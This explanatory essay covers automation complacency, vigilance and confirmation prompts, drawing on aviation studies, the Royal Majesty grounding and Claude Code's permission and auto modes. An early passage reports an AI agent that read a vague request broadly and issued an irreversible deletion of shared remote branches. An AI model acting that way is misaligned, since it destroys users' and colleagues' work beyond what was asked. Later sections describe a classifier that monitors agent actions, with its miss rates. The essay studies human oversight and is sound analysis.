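# When machines ask people to confirm: automation complacency, alert fatigue and over-reliance

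## What does a system ask of a person when it keeps them in the loop?

Many automated systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Pilots watch autopilots, nurses answer the alarms of heart monitors, and programmers approve the commands that software agents propose to run. If a system cannot complete an action without a person's decision, engineers say it has a *human in the loop*. A *confirmation request* is a pause in which the system asks a person to approve or reject an action. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, investigate whether people in these positions catch the mistakes. They have studied this since the 1970s, first in cockpits and control rooms, then in hospitals and computer security, and lately with AI agents.

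An incident with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, shows what a confirmation request involves. In Claude Code, an AI model reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the incident, which is adapted from the company's internal log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and programmers usually keep some branches on their own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some by name, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

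Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user would see the delete command and could approve or reject it by pressing a key. But to answer well, they would have to read the pattern, work out which branches it matches, remember that colleagues may need the copies on the server, and notice that the agent had taken the request more broadly than the user meant it.

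### Watching, answering and approving

Besides approval, a designer can give a person the job of monitoring, in which the system acts alone and the person watches for failures. Nothing prompts the person, so they have to notice trouble themselves. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into the Florida Everglades while on autopilot because the crew had stopped tracking its flight path. Such lapses are the usual sign of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found it in both novices and experts.

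A person may also have to respond to a system's warnings or advice. Airliners carry a device that sounds an alarm when the plane is too close to the ground. The device detects the danger for the pilots, who have to decide whether to believe the alarm. They also have to decide, though nobody asks them to, how carefully to keep checking their height when no alarm sounds.

These jobs are easy to tell apart by what happens if the person falls asleep. The autopilot keeps flying, rightly or wrongly, the ground alarm sounds but nobody pulls up, and the agent that needs approval waits. Requiring approval is probably the safest arrangement for a single action, but it also holds up the work, so a person who wants the work finished has a reason to say yes.

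The same person can do all of these jobs in one session. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. While the classifier allows the actions, the user is at most a monitor. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and prompts the user. The user, who may not have looked at the screen for an hour, then has to work out what the agent was doing and whether it should continue.

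### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe such arrangements on a scale of *levels of automation*. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who were studying how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of the work a computer should do. It has ten levels. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, lists them in plain words, and the branch-cleaning task can illustrate the main ones:

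- **Level 1.** The computer gives no help. The user looks up the branches, decides which are old and deletes them by hand.
- **Level 4.** The computer suggests one course of action, here a list of branches to delete, and the user types the command. (At levels 2 and 3 it offers a full set of options or a short list.)
- **Level 5.** The computer prepares the deletion and carries it out if the user approves.
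- **Level 6.** The computer announces the deletion and goes ahead after, say, thirty seconds unless the user vetoes it.
- **Level 7.** The computer deletes the branches and then informs the user. (At levels 8 and 9 it does so only on request, or only if it computes that the user needs to know. At level 10 the user has no part in the matter.)

Level 5 is *management by consent*, in which the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is *management by exception*, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, the machine does not act at Level 5 but does at Level 6. Writers on aviation also use "management by exception" for systems that set no deadline and carry on until someone interrupts. The Airbus A320 airliner uses consent for its programmed descent from cruising height, which does not begin until a pilot enables it. A flight management computer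 works by exception when it follows its programmed route until the pilots change it.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards exception under high time pressure or heavy workload, or for tasks that mattered less. This is understandable, since an extra question is most annoying to someone who is already busy, but it means pilots would rather hand over the initiative when they have little attention to spare for vetoing anything. The survey measured what pilots want, which may differ from what helps them catch errors.

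Management by exception also makes it hard to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of incidents set in a future air traffic system, in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle only the exceptions. The controllers found it no easier to step in late than early. Stepping in early was tempting, but it was hard to justify because it held up traffic, and hard to carry out because of the work it created.

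For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no higher on the scale than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred action. Deleting shared branches on a vague request is both uncertain and risky, so on this advice the agent should propose a list of branches and leave the user to type the command, rather than offer an approve button. Typing it takes a few more seconds, but a person who has to write out what they are about to delete is presumably more likely to notice a mistake. The aircraft manufacturer Douglas took a similar approach in its MD-11 airliner of 1990. Its engineers automated most of the aircraft's responses to faults in its own systems, but they did not fully automate any step that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

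A single number per task doesn't show how automation varies between the task's stages. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers rate four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The branch-cleaning agent in manual mode is at level 5 for carrying out the deletion, but it found the branches, judged which were old and chose to delete them with hardly any human involvement. The user's approval comes at the final stage and depends on three earlier ones that they may not have seen.

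Some researchers would drop the scale altogether. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* objects to its assumption that a person loses control as automation increases. Claude Code's accept-edits mode is a fair counterexample. The agent changes files in the working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards with software that keeps earlier versions. This mode is more automated than manual mode, but a user who does review the changes doesn't obviously have less control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the scale predicts how people will perform, and so doubt that it gives designers of complex systems much useful guidance. Both objections seem right as far as they go. The levels are still a convenient way to describe who acts and when, but they shouldn't be used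 to predict how well the person will do their part.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People often do something other than what the designer intended. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the possibilities under four terms that the field still uses. They define *use* as choosing to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and disengages it to land by hand.

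*Misuse* is over-reliance, which means depending on a system when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, trusted an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground.

*Disuse* is the opposite failing, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms for much of it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases the system examines. For example, most landing-gear warnings went off if a pilot pulled back the throttles while the wheels were still up. But jets routinely descend at idle power long before they land, so warnings that didn't account for height kept going off when nothing was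 wrong, which gave crews good reason to stop listening to them.

Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for what this does to human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. That work may well be the hard part. Bainbridge (1983) had already called it an irony that the operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced. Confirmation requests can be abuse in this sense. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes permission prompts that ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. A designer who started from what people do well would be unlikely to create that job. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Here, the same prompts could lead one developer to approve everything without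 reading it and another to switch the prompts off.

### Two ways to answer wrongly

Even a person who reads every request can go wrong in two directions.

| | Person approves | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** | The work goes ahead | Needless rejection: the system loses or delays useful work |
| **Bad action** | Missed error: the harm happens | The person prevents the harm |

A human check is meant to prevent harm, but the bottom row alone isn't enough to judge it, because a person who rejects everything also lets no bad action through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are bad. Someone who rejects all 1,000 stops the ten bad actions but also the 990 good ones, which makes the agent useless. If they approve every request instead, all the useful work goes ahead, but so do the ten bad actions.

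Describing a reviewer requires two rates, the share of bad actions they reject and the share of good actions they reject. A person who ignores the content and rejects three requests in ten at random will stop about 30% of the bad actions and about 30% of the good ones, so the check adds only delay. A review carries information only to the extent that the first rate is higher than the second, so an approval rate means little by itself. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of the commands were bad.

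The trade-off between interruptions and missed errors remains when a machine replaces the person. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode, which has two stages. The first is fast and was told to lean towards blocking. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The figure for misses is rough because it rests on only 52 real cases, but the direction is as expected. Anthropic accepted more missed errors in return for far fewer interruptions. Anyone who designs a confirmation request for people makes a similar choice, whether or not they measure it.

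A person's chance of spotting a bad action seems to depend on how many requests came before it, whereas a classifier treats its five-hundredth request in the same way as its first. Asking a person more often therefore adds interruptions and may also catch fewer errors. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own alternative to prompts, and the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, which could skew the comparison. But if the two figures are accurate and a day's work contains ten bad commands, a user who is shown only six of them, early and among few other requests, would catch about one a day. With a system that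 asks about everything, the user would see all ten but catch only about one every two days if they came after the fiftieth prompt.

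## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Anthropic's testers saw a prompt when they let a dangerous command through, but someone monitoring a system has to keep deciding without one, and mostly without noticing, whether to check it again. People tend to check less often if the system has worked every time so far. Aviation researchers had a name for this in the 1970s, but they didn't produce it in an experiment until more than fifteen years later.

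### From an incident code to an experiment

In 1976 Charles Billings and colleagues described NASA's new Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' and controllers' reports of incidents. Analysts sort the reports by code, and one code was complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the research that followed, quotes the definition as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". An analyst could apply this to almost any crew that missed a fault, because the crew would have wrongly assumed there wasn't one. In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener asked whether the term was of any use to air safety, and called for experiments.

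Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone tested for complacency in 1989. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on course to collide. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. If it had made people complacent, they should have been worse at spotting those two conflicts than people who never had the aid, but the experiment found no reliable sign of this. Two failures per person is not much data. The participants also had no other task, which turned out to matter a great deal.

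Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people more to do in the main experiment of *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report of that experiment, describes the procedure. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. For two of the tasks, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level.

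The third task was to watch four gauges with a computer's help. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the middle of its scale, which meant a malfunction. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

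For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some and 9 of the 16 (56%) for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone did four half-hour sessions. The two groups performed about equally well at first but differed clearly after about twenty minutes. Overall, people whose computer varied in reliability caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people whose computer was constant.

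Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did no better than people whose computer missed two, so they can't simply have been matching their checking to the failure rate. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. On this view, people form an impression of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter strengthens that impression. If the device's reliability keeps changing, the impression can't settle. Another possibility is that people notice the change itself and turn their attention back to the gauges. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

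The difference was large enough to more than make up for the alternating computer's extra misses. If a computer catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and a person catches a third of the other two, together they catch about 14.7. The alternating computer catches only 11.5 on average, but a person who catches 82% of the remaining 4.5 brings the total to about 15.2. A computer that caught 99% of malfunctions would do better than either pair, at least until it failed completely.

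The experimenters also tested total failure by switching the automation off for the last twenty minutes, so people had to handle every malfunction themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but never reached the level of the variable group, although both had done well in training, when they watched the gauges without help.

In a second experiment, similar people watched the same gauges but had no other task. They caught nearly all of the computer's misses, whether its reliability varied or not. This probably explains why Thackray and Touchstone had found nothing. The result also rules out the simplest explanation, that people can't monitor a computer or don't care to.

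### When the automation fails only once

Even the more reliable computer in this experiment failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than the automation people use at work. So in 1996, two of the three experimenters ran a version with only one failure in thirty minutes. People who had all three tasks were worse at noticing that failure than they were at noticing malfunctions without automation. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

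In a more recent experiment, reported in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for forty minutes. The automation made two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of the participants caught the overlooked target, while 67% caught the false alarm. The false alarm may have been easier to catch because it gave people something to judge, whereas they had to be watching already to notice the missed target.

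People are especially likely to miss the first failure of a system that has always worked for them, or to notice it late. Researchers call this the *first-failure effect*. Noticing a failure gives people a reason to be more careful with the next one. In the same experiment, trust fell among people who noticed a failure but rose among those who didn't, to whom the automation still seemed to be working.

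Besides experience, what people are told to expect also affects how well they check. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, used a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed to detect one conflict. They varied only what they told participants to expect. Participants were better at catching the failure if it came when they had been led to expect low reliability, even though the automation had never failed for them before. Parasuraman's participants had also been told that their computer was unreliable, but they became complacent anyway. This may be because people soon stop paying attention to a general warning, whereas a warning about a particular period lets them know when to check.

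### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains complacency mainly by attention, although the word suggests a fault of character. It finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

A person with several tasks can properly watch only one at a time. If they neglect a manual task, they see the result at once, because the target drifts or the fuel runs low, but when they neglect the automated task, usually nothing happens. They therefore check the automation a little less often. Each time they do check, it is working, so they trust it more and wait longer before checking again. Eventually a failure starts and ends between two checks, and they miss it.

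How often people check the gauges can greatly affect how many faults they catch. Suppose a fault is visible for ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, and a person looks at regular intervals and always recognises a fault when they look. If they look every 12 seconds, they catch 10 in 12 faults, or 83%. If they look every 30 seconds, they catch a third. These figures happen to be close to the two groups' scores. Detection can fall this far even if people keep checking the gauges but do so two or three times less often, a change they would find hard to notice.

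In the last step, people don't find out that they missed a failure. In Parasuraman's simulation, a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds, and the person carried on without knowing about it. Someone who misses a real fault that does no immediate damage is in much the same position.

Studies of where people look support this account. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for detecting conflicts. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than controllers working without the aid. In the study by Foroughi and colleagues, participants who detected the failures had spent longer looking at the central feed and returned to it more often.

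Incident reports also fit this explanation. Gawron describes a 1996 analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents from NASA's reporting system. Crews most often lost track of their situation through failure to monitor, and they most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Jones and Endsley counted this distraction separately from over-reliance on automation. These findings call for some caution, because the people involved often wrote the reports themselves, and it is easier to admit being busy than trusting a machine too much.

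Looking in the right place isn't always enough. In 1997 Jacqueline Duley and colleagues laid the automated gauges over the tracking display, so that people had the gauges directly in view while steering the target, but they still missed failures. People must therefore have been not attending to the gauges, as well as not looking at them, so a designer can't solve the problem just by moving the gauges to the middle of the screen.

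The evidence is mixed on whether people neglect automation because other tasks need their attention. If they do, those who neglect it more should do better at the other tasks. But the constant-reliability group in the 1992 report was no better at tracking or fuel management than the variable group, which caught far more failures. Bowden and colleagues found that automation lowered people's sense of workload and made them feel less engaged, but did not improve their work on the tasks they still did by hand. However, a companion study in the 1992 report found that people tracked better when a computer took over one of their other tasks, though the benefit shrank with practice.

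Some of the attention people withdraw from automation goes into other work, but some of it seems to serve no useful purpose. Competing tasks may first draw people away from monitoring the automation, and trust may then keep them from returning to it. How much they should monitor it, given how rarely the machine fails, is a separate question.

### A tired watch or a trusted machine?

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch, even when there is no automation to trust. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that went round a blank dial in small regular jumps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*.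 Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, call it one of the most robust findings in attention research.

Complacency and the vigilance decrement can look the same, since in both cases someone fails to notice something. Mackworth's observers had a single dull task and no machine to rely on, and their detection fell because of the time they spent watching. In the 1993 experiment, people with one task did well and people with three did badly, even though their sessions were the same length. A short break might restore a tired observer, but it would do less for someone who is busy with other tasks and has good reason to think the machine is working.

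The two problems can also occur together. In the single-failure study of 1996, a late failure was harder to catch both for people doing three tasks and for people doing only a simple watching task like Mackworth's. Someone who supervises a reliable system for hours faces both problems, and field evidence will rarely show which one caused a particular lapse.

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. The older explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, but this doesn't easily explain how quickly the decline sets in or how quickly people recover after a brief break. In their 2015 *resource-control* account, David Thomson and colleagues proposed that people gradually lose the ability to keep their attention on the task, so their minds wander. Others point to falling arousal, and stimulants such as caffeine do reduce the decline without eliminating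 it.

*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that biology may set a fairly firm limit on how long people can stay attentive. It cites a review of studies in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings, in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. It accepts that the question is open, and also cites opponents who doubt that laboratory results carry over to real work, because experienced operators can use their knowledge of the situation to compensate.

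The case that attention declines over time seems stronger than the case that it hits a hard limit. Sharpe and Tyndall describe an experiment in which participants learned, late in a tiring task, that how much longer they had to work depended on their performance. Their accuracy then returned to its starting level. People who had reached a biological limit shouldn't have been able to recover like this, although the experiment is little guide to whether they could sustain that accuracy for a whole shift.

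Sharpe and Tyndall also argue that perfect sustained attention is impossible, partly because attention fluctuates several times a second. That may well be true, but a lapse of a fraction of a second can't explain why someone misses a pointer that stays out of place for ten seconds, let alone a fault that lasts for a day.

### What practice and expertise change

The people in the constant-reliability group had two hours in which to learn that their computer missed malfunctions, and their detection stayed low. The authors of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The attention account suggests why. Practice helps when people can see their mistakes, and someone who misses a silent failure usually doesn't find out. (Training that deliberately exposes people to failures is another matter.)

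Expertise doesn't remove the problem either, as Metzger's controllers showed. Gawron also describes experiments in which Victor Riley let people choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to a computer. When the computer began to fail, a third of the pilots he tested kept using it throughout the failure.

Experience helps people stay vigilant, though in the studies that Sharpe and colleagues cite, it reduced the decline in vigilance without preventing it. Experienced lifeguards keep scanning efficiently for longer than novices, whose scanning gets worse over time.

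In 2001 Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency, with items about how far they trusted everyday machines such as cash dispensers. Students who scored high were worse at monitoring an automated system. But they were also worse at a tracking task they did by hand, and their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with those on a questionnaire about everyday slips such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore measure general inattention, and it would be a poor basis for choosing who should watch a machine.

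### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It gave a one-second series of chirps and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly west, and nobody realised for more than 34 hours, by which time it was aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

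The officers still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the autopilot's map. A second receiver, using the land-based radio system Loran-C, could have shown the error. The chief officer and the navigator testified that they compared the two from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately. The officer on the last watch treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, so it didn't help when the GPS failed without his knowing.

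The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people are poor monitors of automated systems. The ship's system had been highly reliable for three and a half years, and the investigators thought the officers might therefore have believed they no longer needed two independent sources of position. The GPS had given trouble before, but on those occasions the radar map had moved erratically and an alarm had sounded, so the officers had good reason to think they would notice a fault. This time the alarm compared the receiver's position estimate with the autopilot's. Both estimates were based on the same speed and heading, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

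Other parts of the story fit the experiments less well. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the officers were too busy to look, so boredom and trust explain more here than competing tasks do. In the last two hours, the officer on watch also had evidence that the ship was off course. He never saw a buoy he should have passed, but he told the master he had seen it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported lights that didn't belong on the route, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he did nothing. He was trusting the machine over what other people could see, which goes beyond failing to look.

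The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance, their training and the design of the equipment as probable causes. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where an officer on watch would probably not hear a one-second chirp or see two small groups of letters. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had left the switch unconnected. If it had been connected to a loud alarm, the officers would have known about the fault shortly after leaving Bermuda.

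## How much trust and checking would be right?

With hindsight, the Royal Majesty's officers should have compared their two receivers more often, but it is harder to say how often would have been enough. Comparing them every minute would have left little time for keeping a lookout, and an officer who compared them hourly could still have steered by a false position for most of an hour. Nobody can show that the officers were complacent without some idea of how much checking is enough.

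Experiments like Parasuraman's counted the failures that people missed. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people monitor machines, objected that a person with three tasks will miss some failures however well they divide their attention. They argued that researchers must first work out how often an ideal observer would look. In 2003 Moray called a monitor complacent if they look less often than the ideal observer, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutectic" if they look about as often.

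They also thought the word "complacency" was unfair. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The fault may instead lie in the system's design.

### The cost of looking and the cost of not looking

One simple standard is to weigh the time lost to checks against the harm from undetected faults. Suppose a person checks a system every T seconds, and each check takes c seconds away from work. Faults arise at random at a rate of r per second, and each does h of harm per second until the next check, which always reveals it.

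The checks cost c/T per second. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half an interval and does hT/2 of harm. With r faults per second, the harm comes to rhT/2 per second. The total cost per second is therefore

c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + rh/2 = 0, and so

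T = √(2c/(rh))

If a check takes ten seconds of work, a fault wastes one second of work for every second it lasts, and there is one fault per 5,000 seconds, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 10 × 5,000), or about 316 seconds. If faults are ten times rarer, the best interval is 1,000 seconds.

| Faults | Harm per second (h) | Best interval | Average time to find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
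| One per 5,000 seconds | 1 | 316 seconds | 158 seconds |
| One per 50,000 seconds | 1 | 1,000 seconds | 500 seconds |
| One per 50,000 seconds | 10 | 316 seconds | 158 seconds |

This supports Moray and Inagaki's objection. When faults become ten times rarer, an ideal observer waits about three times as long between checks and so takes about three times as long to find each fault. An investigator who saw only the delay might well call that observer complacent. But the formula doesn't justify checking any less often than that. Someone who checks a tenth as often checks too little, and their total cost is about 74% higher than it needs to be.

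Checking twice as often as the ideal observer, or half as often, raises the total loss by only 25%. A person would have to depart quite far from the ideal rate before it mattered much, at least when the harm is as modest as in this example. If a fault did a hundred times as much harm per second, the ideal observer would check ten times as often.

Two of the formula's assumptions did not hold on the Royal Majesty. The officers' hourly checks relied on the faulty receiver, so they couldn't reveal the fault. The harm also didn't build up evenly, because a wrong position did almost no damage in open water and then all the damage came at once. With this kind of harm, the important thing is to make at least one good check after the fault starts and before it is too late to turn. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C every hour would have given the officers about thirty chances to catch the fault.

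The ideal observer also knows the fault rate, which a real person has to guess from experience. A system that averages one fault per 5,000 seconds, or about 80 minutes, has a 37% chance of running that long without one. A fault-free first 80 minutes is therefore weak evidence that a system has a lower fault rate, though it may seem stronger to the person watching.

People adjust how often they look at something they are monitoring, at least when it moves. In an influential experiment, John Senders had five people watch six dials. How often they glanced at a dial rose linearly with how fast its pointer fluctuated. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) were the first to repeat the study, using modern eye trackers, in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. Senders's results suggest that people watching several gauges normally look less at those that rarely change. This is a problem with reliable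 automation, because its gauges may also show nothing interesting until it fails.

### A model in which reliability drops out

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) took up Moray's challenge in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They had already repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker, and this time the level of reliability did matter. People whose computer stayed 87.5% reliable caught the fewest of its misses, and they looked at the gauges significantly less than people whose computer was consistently less reliable or varied in reliability. To judge whether this was too little, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled the best way to divide looks between the three tasks.

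In the model, a person can look at only one task at a time, and each look lasts a second. Each task has a penalty that runs from 1, if the person never looks at it, to 0, if they look at nothing else. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of the computer's misses that the person also misses. For the other tasks, it is the share of time that the target is outside its window or the fuel is outside its limits. To find out how quickly each penalty falls as a person looks more often, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome and measured how well they did. The best strategy divides looks among the tasks so that the total penalty is as low as possible.

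That strategy turned out to be the same for both levels of reliability, whereas the square-root formula calls for fewer checks when faults are rarer. The results differ because the two calculations weigh a missed fault differently. The formula assumes that every fault does the same harm, so a computer that leaves two faults in ten minutes needs less checking than one that leaves seven. Bagheri and Jamieson told their participants that the three tasks were equally important, and modelled this by treating missing every fault as equally bad however many there are. Each of the two faults then counts three and a half times as much as each of the seven. In the formula, h rises by the same factor as r falls, so the best interval stays the same, as in the last row of the table.

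The right weighting depends on what the person has been asked to do. The formula's weighting is more natural for a designer who wants to limit total damage. Participants who are told that the gauges matter as much as the tracking could reasonably adopt the model's. Parasuraman's participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, so an ideal observer in their place would presumably have looked at the gauges less than would be optimal under the model.

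The formula also assumes that a fault lasts until someone finds it, but in these experiments it disappears after ten seconds. If a person's looks are more than ten seconds apart, halving the number of looks halves both the time spent looking and the number of faults caught. So if every look takes the same time, the person should look every ten seconds or not at all. If each look takes one second from other work and there are two faults every ten minutes, looking is worthwhile when a catch is worth more than 30 seconds of that work. With seven faults, a catch only needs to be worth more than about nine seconds. Someone who values a catch at a minute of work should therefore watch both computers equally closely, even though one is much more reliable.

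Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to the eye movements and found that people with the constantly reliable computer used a less efficient strategy than the others, but that it became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence that complacency did not cause these people's poor monitoring, because if growing trust had led them to check less, their strategy should have become less efficient.

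This conclusion goes a little too far. These people looked at the gauges less than the others and did worse as a result, which sounds like complacency in Moray's sense. Their improvement is evidence against the idea that complacency grew steadily with experience. They may have started with a poor way of dividing their attention and slowly found a better one. The model is also rough. Its cost curve for the fuel task is based on three people, whose results varied widely because performance depended so much on their strategy.

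### Is complacency a folk model?

Other critics wanted to drop the concept of complacency, or at least stop using it as an explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence could show the models to be false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

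Aerossurance discusses an example from May 2015, when a team of track workers near Doncaster, in England, had a near miss with a train. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. They had walked back from the site earlier that day with trains running, nothing had gone wrong, and they assumed that the walk after lunch would be fine too. That explains the incident, and calling it complacency adds little except disapproval. British rail investigators had found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined going back to 2005, so citing it as a cause does little to distinguish one accident from another.

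Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three concepts: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, that computer models can supplement these measures, and that evidence can count against claims about the concepts. They also insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance.

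That last point is a good answer to Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal. Two pilots may hold the same height equally well, one easily and the other with no attention to spare. Their performance would differ only once something else went wrong, but a researcher who had measured their workload could predict which one would struggle.

Still, complacency was not one of the three concepts in the reply, and showing that trust can be measured doesn't show that complacency can. The critics seem right about accident reports, where investigators often infer complacency from the mistake it is supposed to explain. They are less convincing about experiments that record where people look. The claim that someone looked at the gauges less often than a stated standard recommends can turn out to be false, and Bagheri and Jamieson's study was a serious attempt to test it. Complacency in this sense describes behaviour,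 much as Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, and leaves out the self-satisfaction in NASA's definition. But someone has to defend the standard, and after an accident there is rarely a record of where anyone was looking.

### Trusting a system the right amount

People decide how closely to watch a machine by how far they trust it, not by calculating its fault rate. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. It defines reliance as behaviour. Much of the difficulty in measuring trust comes from ignoring this distinction.

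Trust can rest on performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done so far. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether someone is using it for that. The Royal Majesty's officers had plenty of evidence about performance, since their GPS had worked well for years. Knowledge of the process would have helped them more, because an officer who kept in mind that the receiver switched to dead reckoning when it lost its signal would have had a reason to look for the letters "DR".

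Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. They add two further properties, because a person's trust can match the system's reliability on average and still be too high or too low in the cases that matter.

*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose someone uses three systems that are right 60%, 80% and 99% of the time, but expects them to be right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time. Their average expectation is almost exactly right, but they trust the worst system far too much and the best one too little.

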